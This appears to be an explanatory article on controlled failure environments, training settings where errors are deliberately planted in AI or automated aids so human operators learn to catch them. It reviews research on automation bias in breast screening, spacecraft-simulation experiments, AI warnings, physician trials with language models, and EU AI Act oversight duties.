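# Controlled failure environments for training operators to understand how AI systems err

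## What is a controlled failure environment, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A controlled failure environment is a training setting in which an AI system is deliberately made to fail, so that the people who supervise it can learn how it goes wrong before a mistake does any harm. Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, AESIA (2025), describes such an exercise in a guide to human oversight. An AI system reads patients' blood values and proposes doses for their insulin pumps, and a doctor must approve or change every proposal. When someone switches on a "forced error mode", the system proposes a dose that is wrong for the patient, which no patient actually receives. The doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as an error and enter the right dose. The organisation then analyses the doctor's answers to judge how well the doctor can monitor the system. AESIA wants the mode to work only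 in test environments with realistic data, because a deliberate error in live operation could cause a real one.

AESIA invented the case for illustration, but it shows the three properties that define the method: the failures are induced, traceable and contained.

A failure is induced when someone deliberately chooses it. The trainer decides which patient's dose will be wrong and by how much. A lecture on AI errors does not meet this condition, because listeners learn that wrong doses occur but never have to spot one. A borderline example is the training in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a British study. The vendor gave 22 mammogram readers a ten-minute video and 100 past cases, each showing the AI's decision and the correct answer. This offered much more than a lecture, but the readers did not have to find any errors themselves because every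 case came with the answer.

A failure is traceable when a record shows what the trainer changed, when and how. An error that the trainer puts into a system's output is called a planted error. The record makes it possible to hold a debriefing, a review after the exercise in which trainees learn which failures the trainer planted and how they themselves responded. Real incidents seldom have such a record. After a real overdose, investigators must work out whether the sensor, the software or the doctor was at fault, and they may never be sure.

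Containment means the failure cannot affect real patients, roads, accounts or records. An uncontrolled incident does not meet this condition, even if people learn a lot from it afterwards.

A test of the machine alone can meet all three conditions. For example, engineers might feed a pump a false blood reading to see whether its software raises an alarm. They have chosen the fault, logged it and kept it away from patients. But the doctor takes no part in this test, and a controlled failure environment focuses on a person's judgement of the machine.

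### How supervision goes wrong

That person is the operator, someone who supervises an AI or other automated system and can accept, correct or stop what it does, as the doctor does with the doses. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), uses "operator" differently, to mean a provider, importer, deployer or other such party in the supply chain.

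Operators need to know a system's error modes, the recurring ways it goes wrong. For example, a pump system might propose too much insulin whenever a worn sensor reads high.

Two habits keep operators from noticing an AI system's errors. Complacency is checking the system less than its actual reliability warrants. For example, after a month of sensible dose recommendations, a doctor approves the next one without opening the patient's blood results. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on the system's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. A doctor with this habit opens the blood results, but reads the proposed dose first and then finds the numbers compatible with it.

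Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two kinds of mistake that result. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the system raised no alert, as when the pump software doesn't flag a dangerous reading and the doctor misses it too. Their example is driving automation. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. A commission error is following the system's wrong advice, as when the doctor approves an overdose that the blood values on the screen contradict. In the best-known British case of people believing a machine over the evidence, a faulty Post Office accounting system that did not involve AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters.

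The aim of training is trust calibration, which means matching reliance on a system to how reliable it is in the case at hand. A well-calibrated doctor might accept the system's routine doses after a short check, but work out the dose from scratch on the day a new sensor goes in. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes a clinician who forms a view before consulting the system, treats the output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement. Sánchez offers this as a conceptual model, not as an observed type of doctor. Calibration can also fail through too little trust, and Kahn and colleagues include a military case in which bias against the automation caused the harm.

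### What happens when the AI misses a cancer

Some of the clearest measurements of these mistakes among experienced professionals come from breast screening. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British screening programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers judged 60 mammograms without help. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cases in which the AI missed a cancer and another 14 in which it raised a false alarm. The full study appeared in *Radiology* on 14 July 2026.

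On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, or from ten cancers to five or six. These were omission errors, in which readers overlooked tumours that most of them had spotted in the same images six weeks before. They also made slightly fewer eye fixations, 0.44 a second compared with 0.47 before. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the AI had failed to highlight the right area.

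The readers became better at dismissing the AI's false alarms, while becoming worse at finding cancers it had missed. On the 14 false-alarm cases, their median specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%.

A general drift between the rounds could account for part of the drop, since every reader did the unaided round first and both changes were towards flagging fewer cases. Drift would not easily explain why, according to Hall, eye movements changed only where the AI was wrong. The study was also small, used one vendor's product and drew on readers with little experience of AI. Nearly half of the AI's outputs in the test set were wrong, a rate no hospital would tolerate. Sánchez classes the result as a signal, which is about right, because the study is good evidence that the effect exists but poor evidence of its size in a clinic.

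In an earlier experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found the opposite kind of mistake. As Sánchez recounts it, 27 radiologists each assigned 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a category they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had actually written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build credibility and 12 of the next 40 wrong. How often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly depended heavily on whether the suggestion was correct.

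| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are commission errors, and long experience reduced them but did not eliminate them. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 37 percentage points among the very experienced radiologists and about 60 among the inexperienced. The earlier caution applies here too, because the error rate was artificial and no patient's care depended on the answer.

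Wrong advice misled radiologists in 2023, while false alarms hardly affected the readers in 2026. One plausible reason is that the AI gave them different kinds of output. A mark on a region is easy to check, because the reader can look at the spot and see nothing there. If the AI instead assigns a category to the whole image, checking it takes the same work as choosing the category oneself. Sánchez makes a similar argument about diagnostic AI in general and labels it a hypothesis. If it holds, operators of systems that mark regions most need practice with problems the system fails to mark, while operators of systems that categorize whole images most need practice with confident wrong answers.

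Dratsch and colleagues' set-up has nearly everything a controlled failure environment needs. They chose the errors, knew where each one was and kept them away from patients. But they were studying radiologists, not training them, so a training version would add a debriefing.

Radiologists can still do better overall with AI. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. The reader study *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) also found better detection with AI. Its eye-tracking showed that radiologists using AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which may help them when the AI marks the right place but make them more likely to miss a cancer elsewhere.

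People do not always defer to a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked a first opinion that came from either an AI or a colleague. The odds that they overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same bad advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Over-reliance may result as much from how people take advice when they are uncertain as from anything specific to computers.

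The *Radiology* study also prompted disagreement over the remedy. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers want vendors to set their thresholds so that the AI misses fewer cancers. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna who wrote an accompanying editorial, asks for particular care in preparing young radiologists, but she thinks the most reliable safeguard is probably for each hospital to test its AI regularly on its own population. Dratsch, quoted by RSNA News, suggests making users feel accountable for their decisions. Training operators on failures is compatible with all of these proposals, and people would still need to catch the cancers that an AI misses even with a better threshold.

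### Why ordinary work is a poor teacher

The rarity of some errors is one reason not to rely on operators learning error modes on the job, even though that would be simpler. If one kind of error occurs once in 500 outputs on average and an operator sees 20 outputs a day, the error will come up about once in 25 working days, and more than a third of all 25-day stretches will pass without it.

That assumes the operator notices every error. If he or she catches only two in five, close to the rate at which the readers caught cancers their AI had missed, more than 60 working days, or about three months, will pass between noticed errors. The operator will take the rest for correct outputs, so a system that errs once in 500 times will appear to err once in 1,250. Unnoticed errors give the operator no feedback, and he or she remembers them as successes. Four planted errors in one afternoon would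 give the operator as many encounters with errors as 100 ordinary working days, with the answers supplied afterwards. The drawback is that the error rate would be far above the real one, which might teach suspicion instead of judgement.

Even when feedback arrives, it can come very late. Taib and colleagues relied on pathology or three years of follow-up to establish which of their 60 mammograms showed cancer. A reader who misses a tumour may never hear about it, or may hear only long afterwards, when they will hardly remember what the AI had marked.

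The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer. He was talking about disease, which is present in about 0.4% of a North American screening population. If the same is true of AI errors, operators would be more likely to miss each remaining error as a system became more reliable.

People who see errors one at a time can fail to notice how frequent they are. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, Sánchez reports, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Routine use had not revealed this because a clinician who sees one alert for one patient cannot judge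 how a model performs across thousands.

Operators can also learn the wrong lessons from a system that runs smoothly. Shortly before the 2016 crash, Tesla's then president tested Autopilot and wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable with it that he missed his exits while busy with emails and calls. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which drivers who learned driver-assistance systems only by using them misunderstood or misused them after only a few trips. What operators learn can also go out of date. Clauser warns that radiologists used to an AI that performs well may overlook a change in its behaviour after a software update.

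Instruction in advance also has limits. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately. The course was therefore not enough to protect them, though the trial had no untrained group and so cannot show whether the course helped at all. Controlled failure environments rest on the further premise that someone who has experienced a failure will check differently from someone who has only heard about it. Laboratory experiments have tested this premise.

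### What EU law asks of the people who oversee AI

The EU's AI Act is the most prominent law that sets duties for human oversight, and three of its articles are relevant to training. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed one of these articles and postponed the other two.

Article 4 already applies and covers all AI systems. It used to require providers (the companies that supply AI systems) and deployers (the organisations that use them) to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of people's knowledge and the setting in which they will use the system. The new text adds that nobody has to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

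Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, and the amendments did not change their wording. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply such a system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of their own possible tendency towards automation bias. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them.

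These two duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for products whose own legislation protects people equally well.

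None of the three articles requires practice on failures. An employer could try to meet Article 26 with a course, a manual or a simulator. The requirement to "remain aware" is also modest compared with the task in the mammogram research, where experienced readers needed to find a tumour that the AI had not marked. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and those guidelines could be more specific.

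AESIA's guide already presents the forced error mode as a way to meet the Article 14 provision on automation bias. The provider would build the mode, and the deployer would use it for testing before launch and for training. The guide, dated December 2025, is not binding and is awaiting revision in light of the amendments. Its reference list consists of technical standards and includes no experiment on whether doctors who practise on wrong insulin doses get better at catching them.

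## Does living through a failure teach more than being warned of one?

The most direct evidence comes from a series of experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology, in which students looked after a simulated spacecraft with an automated aid that occasionally gave a wrong diagnosis. The aid was an older kind of automation that had little in common with a language model. But like the doctor with the insulin doses, the students could either accept the machine's answer or check it first and perhaps reject it.

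### The AutoCAMS simulation

AutoCAMS simulates the life-support plant of a space capsule. Five subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen (and with it the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and they normally run without help. Occasionally a valve leaks, blocks or sticks open, or a sensor fails, and a red master alarm comes on. The operator has to find the cause and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, while the operator controls the damaged subsystem by hand. If the order was right, the alarm turns green. Otherwise it stays red, and the operator has to keep working by hand until the right repair is complete.

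The automated aid, AFIRA, displays a diagnosis when the alarm comes on. In its most automated version, it also carries out the whole repair once the operator confirms the diagnosis. Operators can check the diagnosis against the plant's raw data (tank levels, flow rates and graphs of each subsystem's recent history). They have to click on each of these to see it, and it then stays visible for ten seconds.

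The clicks let researchers count checks, because the AutoCAMS log shows exactly which readings an operator opened before accepting a diagnosis. In a clinic, an observer can't easily tell whether a doctor who approves a dose has examined the blood results. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes how the team worked out beforehand which readings a person needs to verify each diagnosis. Most faults require two to four readings, and the hardest also require the operator to try a control action. The researchers measure checking as the share of these steps an operator completes, and they count a low share as complacency.

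Operators must fit checking around other tasks. They have to record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and click a "communication link" icon as fast as they can whenever it appears, about twice a minute.

### One false diagnosis at the start

In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used the simulation to test a form of training with 24 participants. Half saw the aid give false diagnoses while they were still learning to use it. The other half were only told that failures might occur, according to *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). In the test that followed, the participants who had seen false diagnoses checked the aid's proposals more thoroughly. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey went on to run a similar experiment with missed alarms.

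It is harder to say whether they also made fewer mistakes, because only five of the 24 participants (about 21%) accepted a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is too few for a useful comparison between two groups of 12.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied a larger group of 88 engineering students in *Misuse of automation* (2010). The students spent about four hours learning to diagnose seven kinds of fault without an aid, and on the second day they had to pass a 45-minute test. On the third day they did a short practice run with AFIRA, in which all its diagnoses were correct. The researchers told all of them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them always to cross-check its diagnoses.

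The researchers then randomly assigned the students to four groups of 22. Only two of the groups received a false diagnosis at the start of the working session. AFIRA then gave each group either five correct diagnoses in half an hour or 20 in two hours, followed by a false one. All the students expected the session to last for five half-hour blocks, so they could not guess that the end was near. The table shows how many students in each group made a commission error by accepting the final false diagnosis.

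| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| All students | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

One early failure was associated with a drop of more than three-quarters in commission errors, but the result is based on only 11 people. If the early failure made no difference, the probability of a gap this large would be less than 3% by Reichenbach and colleagues' chi-squared test, and almost 5% by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better. With one more error in the group that had the earlier failure, the result would not have been significant at the usual threshold.

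The researchers had also expected a longer run of correct diagnoses to make students more careless, but it did not. Among students with no earlier failure, fewer erred after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The click data come from the two groups that worked for two hours. While the aid was giving correct diagnoses, students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. They did not take significantly longer to do so.

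The students rated their trust in AFIRA on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end, in a questionnaire that hid this question among others. In the group with no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell sharply after the final false diagnosis to slightly below its starting level. In the group with an early failure, trust fell straight away and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one false one. These students kept checking almost everything, even as their trust returned.

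This pattern is promising for training because it suggests that people can regain confidence in a system without returning to careless checking. It doesn't show whether lowered trust also leads them to reject good advice, since the final diagnosis was wrong for everyone.

The experiment is not quite a test of training, because the early failure came in the working session, after the practice with AFIRA was over. It was more like a new system going wrong on an operator's first day than like an exercise. No trainer explained the failure to the students afterwards, though the simulation gave some feedback by keeping the alarm red after a wrong repair. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did put the failures into training, but with 24 participants they could conclude much more about checking than about errors.

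The experiment also does not separate the effect of experiencing a failure from the effect of the information it provides. Every student had received the general warning, so the experiment measures what a failure adds to a warning. Part of this may be the knowledge that false diagnoses occur in this plant, and some idea of what one looks like. A trainer could convey much of that in a sentence, for example by telling students that AFIRA had blamed a faulty sensor the day before when the real problem was a blocked valve. No group was told anything so specific. The Berlin experiments therefore support the claim that a failure teaches more than a vague warning, but they do not show how it compares with a detailed one.

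### Opening the data without taking it in

Eleven students made a commission error by accepting the aid's final false diagnosis. Six of them had left some of the necessary readings unopened, so a failure to check could explain their errors. The other five had opened every reading they needed, and those readings contradicted the aid.

Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the student had looked at and what it showed. Four of the five could not answer correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower. Manzey and colleagues point out that the flow would have been standard if the false diagnosis were true. The fourth could not recall how two readings were related, although the log showed that he had opened both. The fifth knew that the data contradicted the diagnosis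 but accepted it anyway, and could give no clear reason. Of the 77 students who caught the false diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had seen.

The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The students kept checking but had stopped paying attention to what they found. A questionnaire is not ideal evidence for this, because a student might have noticed the low nitrogen flow and then misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis.

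Better evidence comes from the timing of clicks in another experiment in the same 2012 article by Manzey and colleagues. In it, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the AFIRA aid, and 14 worked without it. All 42 had been explicitly warned that the aid could fail, but none had yet seen it fail. After 18 correct diagnoses, it gave a false one, and 18 of the 42 accepted it. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard to diagnose.

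Eleven of the 18 had opened everything they needed. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit, spending more time on each one than they had during earlier faults. Those who accepted the false diagnosis kept to their usual pace, a difference that does not depend on anyone's memory.

For a trainer, this means that counting checks is not enough, because someone who opens every screen before approving a wrong output would get full marks for diligence. It is also unclear what the early failure changed in the larger experiment. A rise from 92.0% to 97.4% in the readings opened looks too small to explain a fall from nine errors to two, so the students may also have read the data more attentively. However, they took no longer over their checks, which is some evidence against this. A direct test would compare how long each group spent on the contradictory readings.

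### Can training prevent automation bias?

One of the Berlin researchers also co-wrote the best-known statement that training does not work, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). In this review of earlier research, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also wrote that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice".

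Manzey evidently did not take this literally, because in the 2012 article he and his colleagues cite the review to support their suggestion that training designers should consider giving operators practical experience of failures. A literal reading would leave little point in building controlled failure environments.

The two positions are compatible if "prevented" means "eliminated". Two of the 44 students who experienced an early failure still accepted the final false diagnosis, so the experience reduced commission errors without eliminating them. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias largely to attention, and they find that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one. This gives a reason to expect some errors to remain, because training may change what operators know and how they check, but it doesn't remove competing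 tasks such as recording the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds.

The kind of training also matters. "Simple practice" with an aid that works gives an operator no reason to check it, and may well teach the operator not to. All the AutoCAMS students received instructions, but these were plainly insufficient. Of the students who had only the warning, nine of 44 erred in one experiment and 18 of 42 in the other. Practice on failures differs from both simple practice and instructions. The review's conclusion is therefore sound as a caution against promising too much, but too sweeping if read as proof that no training helps.

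There are better reasons to doubt that the Berlin result would hold up at work. Manzey and colleagues point out that complacency in a real job develops over months or years, while they had to produce it within a few hours. The participants were also students, and choosing the wrong repair put nobody's life at risk.

### Warnings about current AI

Warnings are much cheaper than simulators, so it would be convenient if they worked. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested them in three experiments with a simulated medical AI. Participants looked at pictures of tissue and decided whether each sample showed signs of an invented disease. The rule was simple. If dark cells outnumbered light ones, for example, the sample was positive. (For half of the participants the rule was the other way round.)

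Each participant judged 60 samples with a recommendation from the AI and then another 25 without one. The AI was wrong about ten of the first 60, all of them samples in which the two colours were fairly close, at 40% to 60%. An attentive person could therefore discover the pattern in its errors.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. In the second, 100 of the 198 online participants read a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third experiment, with 243 online participants, repeated the second and added a group that worked without the AI throughout. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of sample on which the AI was always wrong.

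| Experiment | Warned, AI on | Not warned, AI on | Warned, AI off | Not warned, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("20% wrong") | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| 2 (general warning) | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| 3 (general warning) | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

The warnings seem to have helped in the first two experiments. In the third, the same general warning made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. Both groups with the AI did far worse than the people working alone, who misjudged only 4% of these samples in the same phase. Once the AI was off, the unwarned group's error rate differed significantly from that of the people who had never used it, but the warned group's did not. Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that the warning kept people from adopting the AI's bias. They may be right, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the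 evidence is weak.

Vicente and Matute also recommend emphasising an AI's error rate over its accuracy. Students who read "80% correct" misjudged 20% of the critical samples with the AI on, a rate between those of the other two groups. They did not differ significantly from the "20% wrong" group, so the first experiment only slightly supports that advice.

A more useful finding for training is that people could judge fairly well how often the AI was wrong and still follow it when it was. In the first experiment, the students who received no figure estimated that about 22% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The true share, or base rate, was 16.7%. Their estimate was closer than that of either informed group, yet they made the most errors. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people in each AI group said they had noticed errors, and their average estimates were close to 20%. Trust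 calibration requires judging each recommendation, and an overall error rate can't be used to identify which ones are wrong.

These participants had, in a sense, lived through ten failures each, but they learned little from them. In the third experiment, both groups with the AI made more errors on the critical samples in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first, probably because nobody told them when they were wrong. Vicente and Matute describe feedback only for the practice trials, before the AI appeared. An AutoCAMS student who accepted a false diagnosis was left with a red alarm and a subsystem to run by hand, whereas a participant who accepted a false recommendation went on to the next picture. Exposure to errors probably teaches little unless people find out that they were errors, which is the purpose of a debriefing. With a record of the planted errors, a trainer could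 have shown these participants the pattern in a minute or two.

Some evidence suggests that early failures also affect how people use AI. Vicente and Matute cite studies by Nourani and colleagues and by Vered and colleagues in which people who formed a bad first impression of an AI followed its advice less. In the Vered study, telling people about the AI's limitations did not stop them from following its mistakes. Vicente and Matute kept the critical samples out of the first ten trials so that an early error would not interfere with their test of warnings. Their experiments therefore cannot compare a warning with an early failure.

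### Doctors who had taken a course

Training much longer than a brief warning can still leave people vulnerable to AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, mentioned earlier, in which planted errors misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

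The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The physicians had 75 minutes for the six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. For one of the two groups, half of the recommendations were flawed. Using the AI was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group chose to use it.

Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. These averages cover all six cases, but only three of the flawed set's recommendations contained errors.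 If the errors did harm only in those three cases, the loss there was about twice as large.

The researchers planted the errors, so the result does not depend on how often ChatGPT-4o makes mistakes and won't become obsolete just because newer models make fewer. The study had no untrained group, so it does not show how much the course helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 25.

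The same team then tried helping physicians at the moment of decision. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of them. This time both groups received the flawed recommendations, but one group also saw two warning signals. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was a numerical accuracy rating for the individual case, shown with a traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

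The physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be trivial or about as large as the loss in the first trial. The physicians saw both signals together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments could estimate an AI's overall error rate and still accept its errors. Unlike a general warning or a benchmark score, a light that changes from case to case shows physicians which cases to check.

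However, the design probably favoured the light. The researchers deliberately put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, and the three models that produced the rating were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. In ordinary use, several models may well get the same difficult case wrong, and the light would then show green for a wrong diagnosis. A physician who had come to rely on the light would have less reason than before to check the diagnosis.

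The signals also differ from training. They help while they are on the screen, but the trial did not examine how the physicians performed once the signals were gone. The AutoCAMS students had no such signals. The final false diagnosis looked like all the correct ones before it, and the students who rejected it had to notice for themselves that the readings did not fit the diagnosis.

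## Does the lesson carry over to other kinds of failure, and does it last?

In the Berlin spacecraft simulation, students who had seen the automated aid, AFIRA, give a false diagnosis were better at catching the next one. AFIRA also raised an alarm when something broke, before it diagnosed the cause. If it raised no alarm, the students had to notice the fault themselves from the plant's readings. Bahner and colleagues used missed alarms to test how far the lesson of a false diagnosis carried over to another kind of failure.

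### Practice on missed alarms

The experiment began with 24 engineering students, but the researchers excluded one for not following the instructions. They told all the students that AFIRA could fail and warned them to cross-check it. The students then practised with it for an hour on ten faults. For half the students, AFIRA detected and diagnosed every fault correctly. For the other half, it missed two faults and diagnosed the other eight correctly. These students had to write down each fault they noticed, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how they had done, so they would find out about any miss.

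The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. AFIRA missed the tenth and thirteenth, misdiagnosed the last, and handled the rest correctly. A student made an omission error if they didn't report a fault AFIRA had missed before a reading, such as the oxygen level, went beyond the outer limit of its target range.

| | Two missed alarms in training | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
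| Omission errors at the first miss | 18.2% | 80% |
| Omission errors at the second miss | 18.2% | 22.2% |

Students who had practised on misses watched the plant more closely and made far fewer omission errors at the first miss, but the groups were very small. The percentages correspond to errors by 2 of 11 of these students and 8 of 10 who had only the warning, so the count evidently leaves out two of the 12 students in the warning-only group. Even if both had noticed the fault, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance would be below 3% on a one-sided Fisher's exact test.

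The practice made no visible difference to how students handled diagnoses. On average, they opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify AFIRA's diagnoses, with no significant difference between the groups. At the end, 17 of the 23 students (74%) accepted the false diagnosis, in almost equal proportions across the groups. Those who caught it had opened 89% of the necessary readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it.

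With groups this small, a modest benefit could have gone undetected. There is better evidence that the lesson did not carry over. The false diagnosis came at the fourteenth fault, after AFIRA had already missed two faults in the same session for all students, regardless of their training, and most students still accepted the diagnosis without checking it.

Bahner and colleagues also report the reverse pattern from an earlier experiment in their laboratory. Practice on false diagnoses made trainees check diagnoses more, but it did not make them look at the plant more often while no alarm was on. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but it fits the later result.

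### Why the gap closed at the second miss

This is probably because the students who had only been warned had by then experienced a miss themselves. Most of them failed to notice the tenth fault in time, and a reading far outside its range would have made the failure hard to ignore. They apparently learned about as much from one miss during the test as the others had from two in training. Bahner and colleagues interpret the result the same way.

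The practised group's error rate stayed the same, so the thirteenth fault probably wasn't just easier to spot. The result still calls for caution because 22.2% corresponds to 2 of 9 students, which leaves three uncounted. If all three had missed the fault, the rate would have been 5 of 12, or 42%, and the gap would have been narrower but still there.

If a single miss at work teaches the same lesson, training helps mainly with the first failure, though that can still be a large benefit. *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* describes another process-control experiment, in which an aid failed twice in quick succession and the first failure was associated with significantly worse diagnosis and management of faults. Training lets the first failure happen in a simulator, where it harms no one, rather than at work, where in breast screening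 it could be a missed cancer.

Operators can learn from a miss only if they find out about it, and a mammogram reader may never find out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people took advice from AI advisors over repeated conversations. People adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice only when they were given the correct answers afterwards. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every previous trial persuaded them as well as one that had always been right. Untrained operators who get no such feedback at work may therefore be no better prepared for later misses than for the first.

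### A different failure, a week later

A later experiment added a week's delay between training and testing. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control plant with an automatic fault-repair system. Some worked with a fully reliable version, others with one that misdiagnosed faults, and the rest with one that failed to detect them. A week later, they all took a three-hour test that included both a misdiagnosis and a missed fault.

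Those who had practised on misses showed very high automation bias when the system misdiagnosed a fault. They might have done just as badly without the practice, or the practice might have given them false confidence in the diagnoses. Either way, practising on misses did not prepare them for wrong diagnoses, which agrees with the Berlin result.

The training had also instilled different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test. People may still have remembered their training, since they all met the same kinds of failure during those three hours and may have given more weight to what the system was doing now than to what it did in training. In a related experiment, 40 people trained with a system that was either 100% or 50% reliable and then worked with one that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Their training had no strong effect on performance or complacency, but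 they became complacent when the system they were then using was reliable.

### What trainees may be learning

Bahner and colleagues think that trainees learn which function is unreliable. In their experiment, the students who practised on misses saw the alarm work for eight of ten faults, and all eight diagnoses they saw were correct. Anyone who judged each function separately would watch the plant and trust the diagnoses, as most of the students did. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable because calibrating trust requires telling reliable functions from unreliable ones.

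Training operators on the failures of each function would take a lot of work for a general-purpose AI. Suppose a hospital's assistant summarises patients' histories, lists drug interactions and drafts referral letters. A doctor who had practised on missed interactions would check the interactions more carefully, but not the summaries. Bahner and colleagues therefore advise trainers to include failures of every automated function. Trainers can do that for an aid with two functions, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of functions, and it is unclear where one ends and another begins. For example, leaving an allergy out of a summary and leaving an interaction out of a list could count as the same failure or as different ones.

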